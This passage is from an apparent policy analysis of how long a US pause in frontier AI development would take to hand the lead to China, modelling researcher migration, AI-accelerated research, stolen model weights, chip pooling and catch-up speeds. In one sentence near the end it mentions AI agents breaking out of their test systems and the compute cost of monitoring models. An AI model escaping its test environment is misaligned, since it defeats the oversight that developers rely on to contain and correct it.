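The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Some of the others had trained in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. Homegrown researchers can evidently do excellent work, so China does not depend on returnees to stay close to the frontier. But DeepSeek's talented team still had to go back to Nvidia chips after failing to train a model on Huawei's.

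China may be short of one kind of researcher, people who have trained the very largest models. They can get that experience only at a lab with an enormous number of chips. Such researchers could save a Chinese lab a good deal of compute by telling it which promising ideas had already failed in large experiments. A few dozen former OpenAI or Anthropic staff could therefore be worth more to China than thousands of new graduates.

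### Why researchers might leave during a pause

Many people in American AI could plausibly move to China. Qian writes that 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. KrASIA gives a higher share, 38% in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment found that it has risen four percentage points since then, which would make it about 42%. Seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence lab in 2025 were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

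Qian doubts that a brain drain could matter while America slows its AI development. She argues that researchers prefer American labs because these labs have enough compute to try new ideas, work at the frontier and pay much better. In the slowdown she describes, American labs would keep training models. A full pause would weaken the first two reasons. American labs would stop advancing, and the frontier might soon be in China. If the pause also banned experiments, a researcher in Beijing with a few chips would be freer to test ideas than one in San Francisco with thousands of idle chips.

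Today an unhappy researcher can change companies. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year, mainly because Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation", according to the newsletter asiabits. Tencent's chief AI scientist, who returned from the United States, is a different man with the same name. In a pause that covered every American developer, no other American employer could offer the same work.

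A pause may also make Chinese researchers feel less welcome in the United States. It would probably bring more security checks at American labs, because Washington would worry about China stealing unreleased models. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese already said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

Beijing could afford to close the pay gap. For example, a hypothetical offer of $5 million a year to each of 200 experienced researchers would cost $1 billion a year, or about 8% of China's private AI investment in 2025. American companies would struggle to outbid such offers if a long pause reduced the value of their shares, which are a large part of many employees' pay.

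### Why they would probably matter little at first

Very few Chinese-origin researchers have left the United States for China each year. If the sample represents all authors at the 2025 conference, between 3,100 and 3,700 Chinese-origin authors work in the United States. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, 50 to 65 of them would move to China each year. If a pause made departures five times as common, about 260 to 330 would move each year, adding roughly 3% to the 10,500 authors already working in China. Very few researchers of other origins would be likely to follow, since so few move there now.

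This comparison treats all researchers as equal, but the danger comes from a small number of exceptional people. Beijing would be most likely to put those same people on its travel list. A researcher with a home and children in California who moved to China would have to accept that the whole family might need permission to go back to visit friends. A Chinese company could try to get around this by hiring in Singapore, but after the Manus affair Beijing might not allow it to do important work abroad.

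Many researchers would also wait to see how long the pause lasted. Someone who expects to be training models again in six months has little reason to give up an American salary and perhaps the right to return. Companies can offer researchers other work during the pause, as Anthropic did when it moved engineers to safety and security. Some researchers would support the pause, probably including many who signed the open letter in July.

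Those who did move would need time to become useful. Suppose a researcher resigns three months into a pause, takes three months to move, and spends another three learning the new lab's systems and testing ideas on small models. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that a lab needs about three months to train a model with a method it already understands, so the first model to benefit would appear about a year after the pause began. If Chinese labs are about seven months behind and keep up their pace, they would have caught up by then, and the newcomers would mainly affect how far China moved ahead afterwards.

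Building a new lab takes longer. Yang founded Moonshot in 2023, and three years later its Kimi K3 was still four to five months behind the best American models. Returnees who joined an existing lab could move faster, but they would share its chips with the people already there.

The risk would grow in the second year of a pause, when more researchers would have given up waiting and the first to leave would be running projects. A government that planned a long pause could reduce this risk by giving foreign researchers secure visas, which Sheehan and Zhuang recommend in any case. It could also let paused labs continue research that does not make models more capable, so that staff still had interesting work. Over five years or more, students' choices would probably matter more than the departures of established researchers. A Chinese graduate who wanted to work on the most advanced models would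 have little reason to go to a country that had stopped building them.

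## What could make a country catch up faster than the trend suggests?

Researchers who moved to China would change its pace only slowly. Three other developments could change it faster: AI systems that do much of the work of AI research, the theft of a finished American model, and a government decision to pool rival companies' chips. A theft could close most of the gap at once. The other two would take months to have an effect, and China's chip shortage would limit both.

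### AI that speeds up AI research

A lab can use its own models to write code for experiments, run the experiments and suggest what to try next. If this produces better training methods, the lab's next model will be more capable and better at the same research. A lab in a holdout country could complete this loop, but a paused American lab could not train the next model.

Chinese labs can use AI to speed up their research before they reach the frontier. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on China, they already do this with American models. The trend therefore already includes part of the speedup.

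American companies report large gains from using AI in their own work. Anthropic staff estimated in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's engineers were merging roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these numbers measures how much faster the models improve. An engineer can write eight times as much code without having more good ideas. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed a broader group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The Institute for Progress points out that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in capability growth as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend.

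Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself, so that progress kept accelerating even if a lab added no staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

- **Return to research:** how fast training methods improve, relative to the growth in research effort. They set this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
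- **Effect of better methods on capability:** about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- **Effect of capability on research:** how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. This is the least certain of the three.

Each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

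Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain, starting from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's best model has gained 16 points since then. If productivity rose four-fold over the same period, each point added about 9%. They consider the four-fold figure very likely too high, and the gains in METR's survey would give only 2 to 4% per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

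That conclusion depends on how fast methods are improving. If efficiency rises 10-fold a year, as Ho guessed for Epoch AI, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough, though a gain of 2 to 4% would still be too small.

A holdout could also gain time from a weaker feedback loop, in which better models make its researchers more productive. Suppose it starts 6 points behind a frozen frontier and would need seven months to catch up at its past pace. If each point made its researchers 9% more productive, they would be about 70% more productive by the time it caught up. Better methods account for roughly half of capability growth on Ho and colleagues' numbers, so this would save the holdout about a month. If each point added 2 to 4%, it would save one or two weeks.

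The effect could be much larger after the holdout caught up, especially if the pause had started late. The AI Futures Project uses the term Automated Coder for the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its team members' median estimates for reaching this point range from 2027 to 2030. A holdout that caught up would have a large automated workforce if American companies had paused after that point, but very good assistants if they had paused before it.

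### Why chips would still limit the holdout

AI systems that do research need chips to run, to carry out experiments and to train new models. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute grows into a lead in methods, because a lab with more chips can test more ideas. But during a pause that covered research, the American lead in compute would go unused.

Better methods may also need more training compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T both start at 1 and AI researchers then quadruple A alone, capability stays at 1. Under the usual formula, A × T, it would rise to 4.

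The real relationship probably lies between the two formulas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's methods may work best at large scale partly because labs have always expected to have more chips. A country outside the pause with a fixed number of chips would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work well with that number.

AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. It helps most where a lab can check results quickly, as with the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Kimi K3 is already at the frontier on one test of writing such code. But if the code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double the speed.

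### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, so a holdout that stole them would have the model without repeating the training. It could run the model without safeguards, train it further and use it for its own AI research. Unlike distillation, theft would close the gap with that model immediately, although the holdout would still have fewer chips to run it on.

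The Institute for Progress writes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. No commercial AI data centre is close to Security Level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale. The institute expects foreign states to prioritise theft if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research. This is a judgement about what attackers could do, not evidence that a state has already stolen a frontier model.

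Theft is a threat with or without a pause. If American companies kept training, a state that could break in repeatedly could steal each new generation of models and never fall far behind. If the companies paused, one theft could end the American lead in models, but further thefts would add little because there would be no new models to take. The most valuable targets would be unreleased models.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead later. Suppose China is eight months behind and could steal the next American model within a month of its completion. If American companies race ahead, their lead will soon shrink to one month. If they stop for five months to secure their systems, China will narrow the gap to three months. If the new security works, American companies will keep that three-month lead and can extend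 it once they restart.

In this example, a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than seven months, since a longer one would shrink the lead by more than the theft would. The pause also has to make the weights secure. RAND estimates that a small demonstration data centre secure enough to protect model weights would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. Its experts think builders could use existing chips and would need no research breakthroughs. But these centres would only run finished models. Securing the much larger clusters that train models would be harder, because many more people and programs need access to the weights.

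### One national project

China's chips are spread across many companies, and pooling them would give one lab far more than any Chinese lab has now. Xi Jinping said in February, while visiting a technology park near Beijing, that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report.

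How much pooling chips would help depends on how many Beijing could gather. One leading Chinese lab may have about 106,000 H100-equivalents. By Zakaria's numbers, Chinese companies owned about 690,000 H100-equivalents of American chips at the end of 2025, not counting the weak H20s. The table uses the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute.

| Chips in the project | H100-equivalents | Compared with one lab | One-off gain |
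|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the stronger American chips | 340,000 | 3.2 times | 5.5 months |
| All of the stronger American chips | 690,000 | 6.5 times | 9 months |
| Every AI chip Chinese companies own | 1.8 million | 17 times | 13 months |

The last row is unrealistic, because it would leave no chips to serve users and includes many that are poorly suited to training. Even the first row may be too high, because the largest technology companies probably own many more chips than a typical lab. If one of them already had 200,000 suitable chips, a pool of 340,000 would gain it only about 2.5 months. Pooling might therefore gain a country two to six months of progress.

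The gain from combining chips in a single project would also take time. The chips sit in different data centres and run different software, so at first they would be more useful for experiments and for running AI systems that do research than for one large training run. A single project could also stop rival labs from repeating one another's experiments, but it would lose the benefit of several teams trying different approaches.

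### Why Beijing has not pooled its chips

Pooling would conflict with Beijing's other goals for AI. Enikos reports that the leadership puts uses in factories, hospitals and schools ahead of the race to build AI that matches human intelligence, partly because China's population is ageing and shrinking. A national project would take chips away from those uses. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is "mobilizing every resource" to meet customers' demand and that shortages limit how fast it can expand, according to The Siasat Daily's *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful AI chip ahead of US talks*.

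More Chinese companies are building AI models. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building their own, and compares them with Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism". Competition has kept Chinese labs within months of the frontier, so Beijing has had little reason to end it.

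The government supports this competition mostly with money and infrastructure. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the technology park that Xi visited gives companies free compute. This support matters because China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

The Chinese government is also encouraging larger clusters. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* describes a plan by JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads to build a cluster of that size with Chinese chips and rent out its capacity to other companies. The article does not give the chips' speed. If they were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, the cluster would have the computing power of 50,000 H100s, about half of what one leading lab may already have.

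China's official compute target does not look like a crash programme either. The industry ministry wants national AI computing capacity to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). To meet that target, capacity would have to grow roughly 40 to 50% a year, compared with 177% in the year to June.

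An American pause could give the Chinese government a much stronger reason to concentrate the country's AI efforts, because a few months of concentrated work might put China in the lead instead of only narrowing the gap from eight months to five. The government could order companies to hand over chips, but their customers would get worse service and the United States would probably impose harsher controls.

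### What could slow a holdout down

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute and could have well over a hundred times as much with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. It thinks the tighter controls would add several months to the American lead, which could exceed two years if companies also stopped distillation. Anthropic thinks closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both organisations advocate these measures, and their estimates assume governments enforce them well.

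Controls on chipmaking machines would work slowly. A bill called the MATCH Act would require Washington to seek a ban on selling China any of the older lithography machines that SMIC uses to make its most advanced chips. But SMIC would keep the machines it has, and Chinese labs would keep their chips. During a pause of a year or less, limits on renting and smuggling chips would slow Chinese labs more.

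Beijing might also regulate its own labs. The AI Futures Project thinks China could follow an American pause because it also wants AI development to be safe. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, has said that AI should remain under human control, but his statement doesn't commit the government to anything specific.

A serious accident would probably have more influence than an American example. A Chinese lab that automated its research could face the same problems that led American companies to stop, such as agents that break out of their test systems. Preventing these problems uses chips, and a Chinese lab with a fixed stock would have to give up about a sixth of its work to monitor its models as closely as OpenAI now does.

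## How long a pause would hand over the lead?

If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies did not, Chinese models would probably catch up within seven to twelve months. A six-month pause would then leave the United States a little ahead, and a one-year pause would leave the two countries about level. After two years China would be ahead, perhaps by about half a year. The two-year estimate is the least certain because it depends on how fast Chinese labs can advance without a leader to follow, which they have never had to do.

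### What the published estimates measure

Published estimates of the American lead run from four months to two years. Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions.

Former White House adviser David Sacks estimated the gap at six to nine months but gave no method, and Moriarty (2026) reported his estimate in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Like the AI Futures Project's "raw" lead of four to eight months and Epoch's average of seven, it describes how far Chinese labs trail while American labs keep advancing. If the gap stays at seven months, Chinese labs have been advancing about as fast as American ones, but they had newer American models to learn from the whole time. The gap does not show how fast they would advance without new American models.

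Other estimates are based on chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that America has ten times as much compute as China. He judged this to be worth a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He was writing about light safety rules, which he expected to add 1 or 2% to the cost of a training run. That would shrink the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold and, by his conversion of compute to time, shorten the lead by less than a week.

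Alexander's argument works for a rule that uses up a little compute, but not for a pause, which uses up time. A company that stops for a year may still have ten times as many chips as its rival, but its best model is a year old. He also converts the compute advantage into a lead of one to two years, which looks too generous because Chinese models are about seven months behind.

ChinaTalk attributes the difference to copying. It puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind today, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs closely. The longer estimate is for a world in which China never had that help, so it is not a catch-up time either. Together, though, the estimates suggest that Chinese labs would need six or seven months to catch up if they kept their full speed during a pause, and 13 or 14 if they got no further help. The actual time should fall between the two,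 because they could keep learning from released American models until they had matched them.

Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is a policy goal, not an estimate of the present lead.

A few people have forecast when China will reach a particular level of capability, which is more relevant to a pause. Sacks said in May that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced cyber capabilities within "six months or so", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. If he meant the level of Claude Mythos Preview, his forecast was probably too early, because 80,000 Hours was still waiting for a Chinese model of that standard late in the year.

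Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be less than nine months after the launch of Mythos Preview. Tang has a company to promote, but his forecast is consistent with scaling01's trend lines, which reach the same level after 8.6 to 11 months. Those trend lines are quite uncertain, with 90% intervals of 7 to 10.6 months for Moonshot, 6.6 to 12.5 for Z.ai, and 8.7 to 14.4 for the best Chinese models together.

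All these forecasts assume that American labs carry on and that Chinese labs keep getting better models to copy. Only the AI Futures Project has estimated directly how long China would need if the United States halted. It estimates about a year, on the grounds that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The project shows no calculation for this judgement.

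| Source | Estimate in months | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, raw lead | 4 to 8 | the gap today |
| Moriarty, quoting Sacks | 6 to 9 | the gap today |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 | the gap today |
| ChinaTalk | 13 to 14 | the gap if China could not follow closely |
| Astral Codex Ten | 12 to 24 | the lead that ten times the compute is worth |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 | the lead that stricter policy could secure |
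| scaling01 | 8.6 to 11 | time to reach Mythos Preview's level on past trends |
| AI Futures Project, halted leader | about 12 | time to catch up if the United States stopped |

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a follower catches a leader that has stopped. In the model, the follower's own research moves it forward at a steady speed, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The follower always has plenty to copy while the leader keeps moving, but once the leader stops, copying adds less each month until the follower has only its own research.

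In the simplest version, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months. Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is the original gap multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u. This multiple is close to 1 if the follower copies very little, so a six-month gap would take about six months to close. For a six-month gap to take the AI Futures Project's twelve months, the multiple must be 2 and u about 3.9, which means copying would supply about 80% of China's progress when the leader stops. The share would be 94% if the gap were four months and 58% if it were eight.

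The lead also shrinks fastest early in the pause. If the gap is six months and the rival takes twelve months to catch up, then by Gan's formula the leader is 3.5 months ahead after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine, so more than two-thirds of the lead is gone halfway through.

Gan chose the model's settings to reproduce the AI Futures Project's figures, so the model cannot confirm them. It does show that, on those figures, China would need a full year to catch up only if most of its progress came from American labs. Someone who thinks distillation matters little, as Lambert does, should therefore expect China to catch up sooner if the leader paused.

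Gan also has a fuller version, in which compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The next table gives its results for different followers, all starting six months behind. The first four were progressing as fast as the leader before it stopped. The fourth has half the leader's compute and copies nothing.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Months to catch a halted leader |
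|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| none | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| none, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The same six-month gap can therefore mean a catch-up time of anywhere from about four months to a year. Compute can help narrow this range. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips does its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed, and one with a sixth of the chips does so at about 0.4 of that speed. These two compute ratios fit China best, for single labs and for the country as a whole. The resulting speeds are close to those in the second and third rows, which suggests a catch-up time of roughly 7.5 to 9.5 months.

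The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year would hold only if the follower were much weaker, with its research running as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. That share is lower than any published count of China's chips implies. It is within the range given in January by Lin Junyang of Alibaba, who said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). But Chinese executives have a reason to stress the shortage, since they want access to more chips. The square-root rule is also an assumption, so the shorter estimate is only a little better founded than the longer one.

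Governments could lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's model, it rises from 12 months to 14.9 if copying becomes half as fast, to 13.5 if the follower's own research slows by a quarter, and to 13.3 if the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, which is roughly what tighter chip controls might do. With any one of these changes, the follower would still catch up during a two-year pause. Gan did not estimate how hard each change would be to achieve.

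If China joined a pause and later broke it in secret, it would catch up faster than if it had never joined, because both countries would have gone on adding chips in the meantime. Gan's 12-month estimate falls to 8.6 months if China breaks the pause after one year and to 5.7 months if it does so after two, even though the gap between the models is the same.

### A simple model of the pause

The model below shows what these estimates would mean for pauses of different lengths. It is only an illustration with round numbers, and none of the sources above uses it. It needs three inputs:

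- **G, the starting lead**, in months of American progress.
- **a, the catch-up speed**, which is how fast the holdout advances until it reaches the frozen frontier.
- **b, the solo speed**, which is how fast it advances after that.

A speed of 1 means one month of progress per month, the American pace before the pause. The paused country returns to that speed after the restart.

While the holdout is behind, the remaining lead after a pause of P months is G − a × P. The holdout draws level after G ÷ a months. If the pause lasts longer than that, the holdout ends up ahead by b × (P − G ÷ a) months.

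In the middle case, the American lead is seven months. The holdout catches up at 0.7 of the American pace, then advances at half the American pace once it is level. A six-month pause shortens the lead by 4.2 months (0.7 × 6), to 2.8 months. The holdout draws level after ten months. In a one-year pause, it then has two months at half pace and finishes one month ahead. In a two-year pause, it has fourteen months at half pace and finishes seven months ahead.

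| Case | G | a | b | Lead gone after | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow holdout | 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18 months | 6 ahead | 3 ahead | 2.4 behind |
| Middle | 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 months | 2.8 ahead | 1 behind | 7 behind |
| Fast holdout | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 months | 1.6 behind | 6.4 behind | 16 behind |

The last three columns show how many months ahead or behind the paused country would be when it restarts. A fast holdout would overtake it before even a six-month pause ended, while a slow one would still be behind after a full year.

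The model assumes the holdout moves at a steady speed until it catches up, while in Gan's version copying is fastest at the start. If a seven-month lead disappeared after ten months but copying slowed in that way, a six-month pause would leave a lead of 2.2 months instead of 2.8. In the same calculation, the holdout's own research runs at 0.47 of the American pace, so a solo speed of 0.5 is at least consistent with the rest of the middle case.

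American capabilities also grow more in some months than in others. If the pause began just after a jump like the one Mythos Preview made in hacking, the last few months would have brought unusually large gains. The holdout would then need longer to catch up than its earlier speed suggests.

A government can end a pause early. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, which is one reason it thinks a domestic pause is safe to try. But labs would then need time to train a better model, roughly three months by Ho's estimate if they already understand the method. In the middle case, the holdout would close 2.1 months of the gap during that training, so the paused country would have to restart by month seven to stay ahead throughout. It could wait until month 15 if the holdout were slow, but would have to restart after one month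 if the holdout were fast.

Washington would therefore need to know fairly early which kind of holdout it faced. Chinese model releases would give it some of that information, but late, and a lab that expected to take the lead might stop releasing its best models. Strong unreleased American models would make the decision easier, because companies could release them while training something better.

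### How long recovery would take

Once the paused country restarts, it closes the gap at the difference between the two countries' speeds. If it is seven months behind and advances at speed 1 while the holdout advances at 0.5, it catches up after 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. In the middle case, a two-year pause would therefore leave the United States without the best models for 28 months, 14 before the restart and 14 after.

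After a pause, a developer that had lost staff and spent a sixth of its compute on monitoring might progress at only 0.8 times its old pace. One with far more chips and better methods might reach 1.5 or 2 times its old pace for a while. The table shows how many months it would take to catch up.

| Case and length of pause | Months behind at restart | Restart at 0.8 | Restart at 1 | Restart at 1.5 | Restart at 2 |
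|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, 12 months | 1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Middle, 24 months | 7 | 23 | 14 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Fast holdout, 6 months | 1.6 | never | 8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Fast holdout, 12 months | 6.4 | never | 32 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Fast holdout, 24 months | 16 | never | 80 | 23 | 13 |
| Slow holdout, 24 months | 2.4 | 6 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Restarting at 1.5 months of progress per month halves the recovery time in the middle case. Against a fast holdout, it cuts the time by more than two-thirds, because the paused country would otherwise gain only 0.2 months per month. The ability to restart quickly is therefore most valuable when a pause does the most damage.

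The leader recovers much more strongly in Gan's model. It pauses for 36 months, and the follower passes it during that time. But the leader's compute doubles every six months during the pause, so it restarts with 64 times as many chips, which in this model makes its research eight times as fast. It then needs 3.6 months to do work that would have taken 18 months without the pause. It reaches AI that outperforms top human experts at month 39.6, before the follower does, because the follower's research runs at 0.13 times the leader's pace. In the middle case, a restart at five times the old speed would make up a seven-month deficit in less than two months.

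That result depends on chip purchases doubling every six months for three years while companies have no new models to sell. Investors might not pay for that.

The Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute gives a more modest estimate. If the number of American chips doubled every year, it would quadruple during a two-year pause, adding about 6.5 months of lead once companies had used the chips to train new models. That would offset nearly all of the seven-month deficit in the middle case, but less than half of the 16-month deficit against a fast holdout.

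After drawing level, the United States would need another 14 months to rebuild its original seven-month lead at the speeds in the middle case. It would probably need longer, because Chinese labs would start copying again as soon as American models were better. The compute-based estimates describe the lead that an advantage in chips tends to produce over time, so they suggest how large the American lead would eventually be after a pause, but not how soon it would reach that size. If the advantage in chips survived and Chinese labs could copy as they do now, the lead should return towards its present size.

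### Which number matters most

The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time, using the values from the fast and slow cases. The last column assumes a restart at speed 1.

| Input changed | After 12 months | After 24 months | Months to draw level after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (middle case) | 1 behind | 7 behind | 14 |
| Starting lead of 4 months | 3.1 behind | 9.1 behind | 18 |
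| Starting lead of 9 months | 0.6 ahead | 5.6 behind | 11 |
| Catch-up speed of 1 | 2.5 behind | 8.5 behind | 17 |
| Catch-up speed of 0.5 | 1 ahead | 5 behind | 10 |
| Solo speed of 0.8 | 1.6 behind | 11.2 behind | 56 |
| Solo speed of 0.4 | 0.8 behind | 5.6 behind | 9 |

For a pause of a year or less, the starting lead and the catch-up speed almost entirely determine the outcome. The solo speed has little effect because the holdout has little time to advance at that speed. For a two-year pause, the solo speed matters most. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the recovery time, since it increases the holdout's lead and slows the paused country's recovery. At a solo speed of 1, the paused country would never catch up unless it restarted at a faster pace.

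The starting lead is the best measured of the three. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July, Epoch's average is seven months, and ChinaTalk raises that to nine to allow for unreleased models. New chip rules and defences against distillation might widen the gap before a pause began, while pooling China's chips would narrow it. If a national project gained China four months, the lead in the middle case would last just over four months instead of ten.

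There is less evidence on catch-up speed. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese labs have improved at 0.55 to 1.1 times the pace of American labs. The low end compares Moonshot with Anthropic, and the high end compares Z.ai with OpenAI, which gained only 14.3 points a year on Epoch's index. The Chinese labs had steadily improving American models to copy, so they would probably progress more slowly if a pause stopped those improvements.

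The AI Futures Project's figures imply a lower average, since covering four to eight months of progress in a year is a speed of 0.33 to 0.67. Moonshot reportedly feared that it would need twice as long between major releases without foreign chips, which also suggests a lower speed. But a lab can sometimes advance without a new model to copy. Epoch AI's examples of researchers rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models show that knowing something is possible can be enough. A speed of 0.7 is a reasonable middle value, but it could easily be wrong by 0.2 in either direction.

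Nobody has observed the solo speed, because no Chinese lab has yet led the general frontier. The available guesses disagree widely:

- Ho and colleagues' estimates imply about 0.5 for a lab whose stock of chips stays the same.
- Gan's model gives 0.13, or between 0.25 and 0.4 if one feeds it the published compute ratios.
- The Institute for Progress's numbers imply an average of about 0.6 up to month 24, counting the months in which Chinese labs would stand still after drawing level.

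The lowest possible solo speed is zero. *America First*, an essay written soon after the July open letter, considers whether Chinese progress might just follow American progress. If it did, a slowdown in the United States alone would slow both countries, and no treaty would be necessary. In the model, a solo speed of zero would mean that China caught up and then stopped, so the United States would be ahead again as soon as it restarted. The essay calls the idea speculation without much empirical grounding. A speed of exactly zero is hard to believe, because DeepSeek has invented methods of its own and Chinese labs have enough chips to test new ideas.

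The solo speed could also be higher than any of these guesses. If Chinese labs had matched American models that could already do most AI research, a speed of 0.8 would no longer look extreme, even with China's shortage of chips. For a long pause, how capable AI is when the pause begins may therefore matter more than the exact size of the initial lead.

ByteDance has decided to stop distilling other companies' models, so its next few releases should show how fast a well-funded Chinese lab improves without that help. They will still overstate how fast it would improve on its own, because ByteDance can keep reading American research and imitating American products, and there would be much less of both during a long pause.

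## Would a partial slowdown cost less of the lead than a full halt?

American labs would lose less of their lead in a slowdown than in a halt of the same length, because Chinese labs would be chasing models that kept improving. By a rough calculation, two years at half speed would leave American labs about a month and a half ahead of China, while a two-year halt would leave them about seven months behind. The loss also depends on which part of AI development a government slows. Delaying the release of finished models might not reduce the lead at all.

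The calculation uses Li Gan's model of research and copying, with inputs that match the middle case for a halt. China starts seven months behind, its own research runs at 0.47 of the American pace before the slowdown, and copying closes 7.6% of the gap each month. When the leader slows, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less to copy and slows too. The gap settles at (v − s) ÷ δ months, where v is the leader's new speed, s is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader stays faster than the follower's own research.

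| American speed (old pace = 1) | Lead after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0 (halt) | 2.2 | about 1 behind | about 7 behind |

The result depends heavily on s, the speed of Chinese labs' own research as a fraction of the old American pace, and nobody has measured it. If s were 0.8, a leader at half speed would lose its lead after about 18 months.

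### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project's split of compute gives 70% to customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to improving capabilities. Outside auditors with broad access inside the companies would check these shares. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of all the work they counted as safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability work would pay for all of that work but share the benefit with its competitors.

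Chinese labs could read the published work too, so the project would let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would also start the safety share at about 5% and raise it only if the research did not improve capabilities much.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. The next table uses the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute to estimate how much lead such a company would lose if a rule cut that share.

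| Share left for capability work | Cut in research compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | half | about 3 months |
| 12.5% | three-quarters | 6.5 months |
| 10% | four-fifths | 7.5 months |
| 5% | nine-tenths | 11 months |

The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the 10% row probably describes its proposal best. A company would lose this much of its lead once, not every month, if its chips and methods kept improving at their old rates. But it could run fewer experiments, so its methods would probably improve more slowly and the loss would grow over time. In Gan's model, a halt of less than four months loses as much of the lead as halving research compute, and a nine-month halt loses as much as the three-quarters cut.

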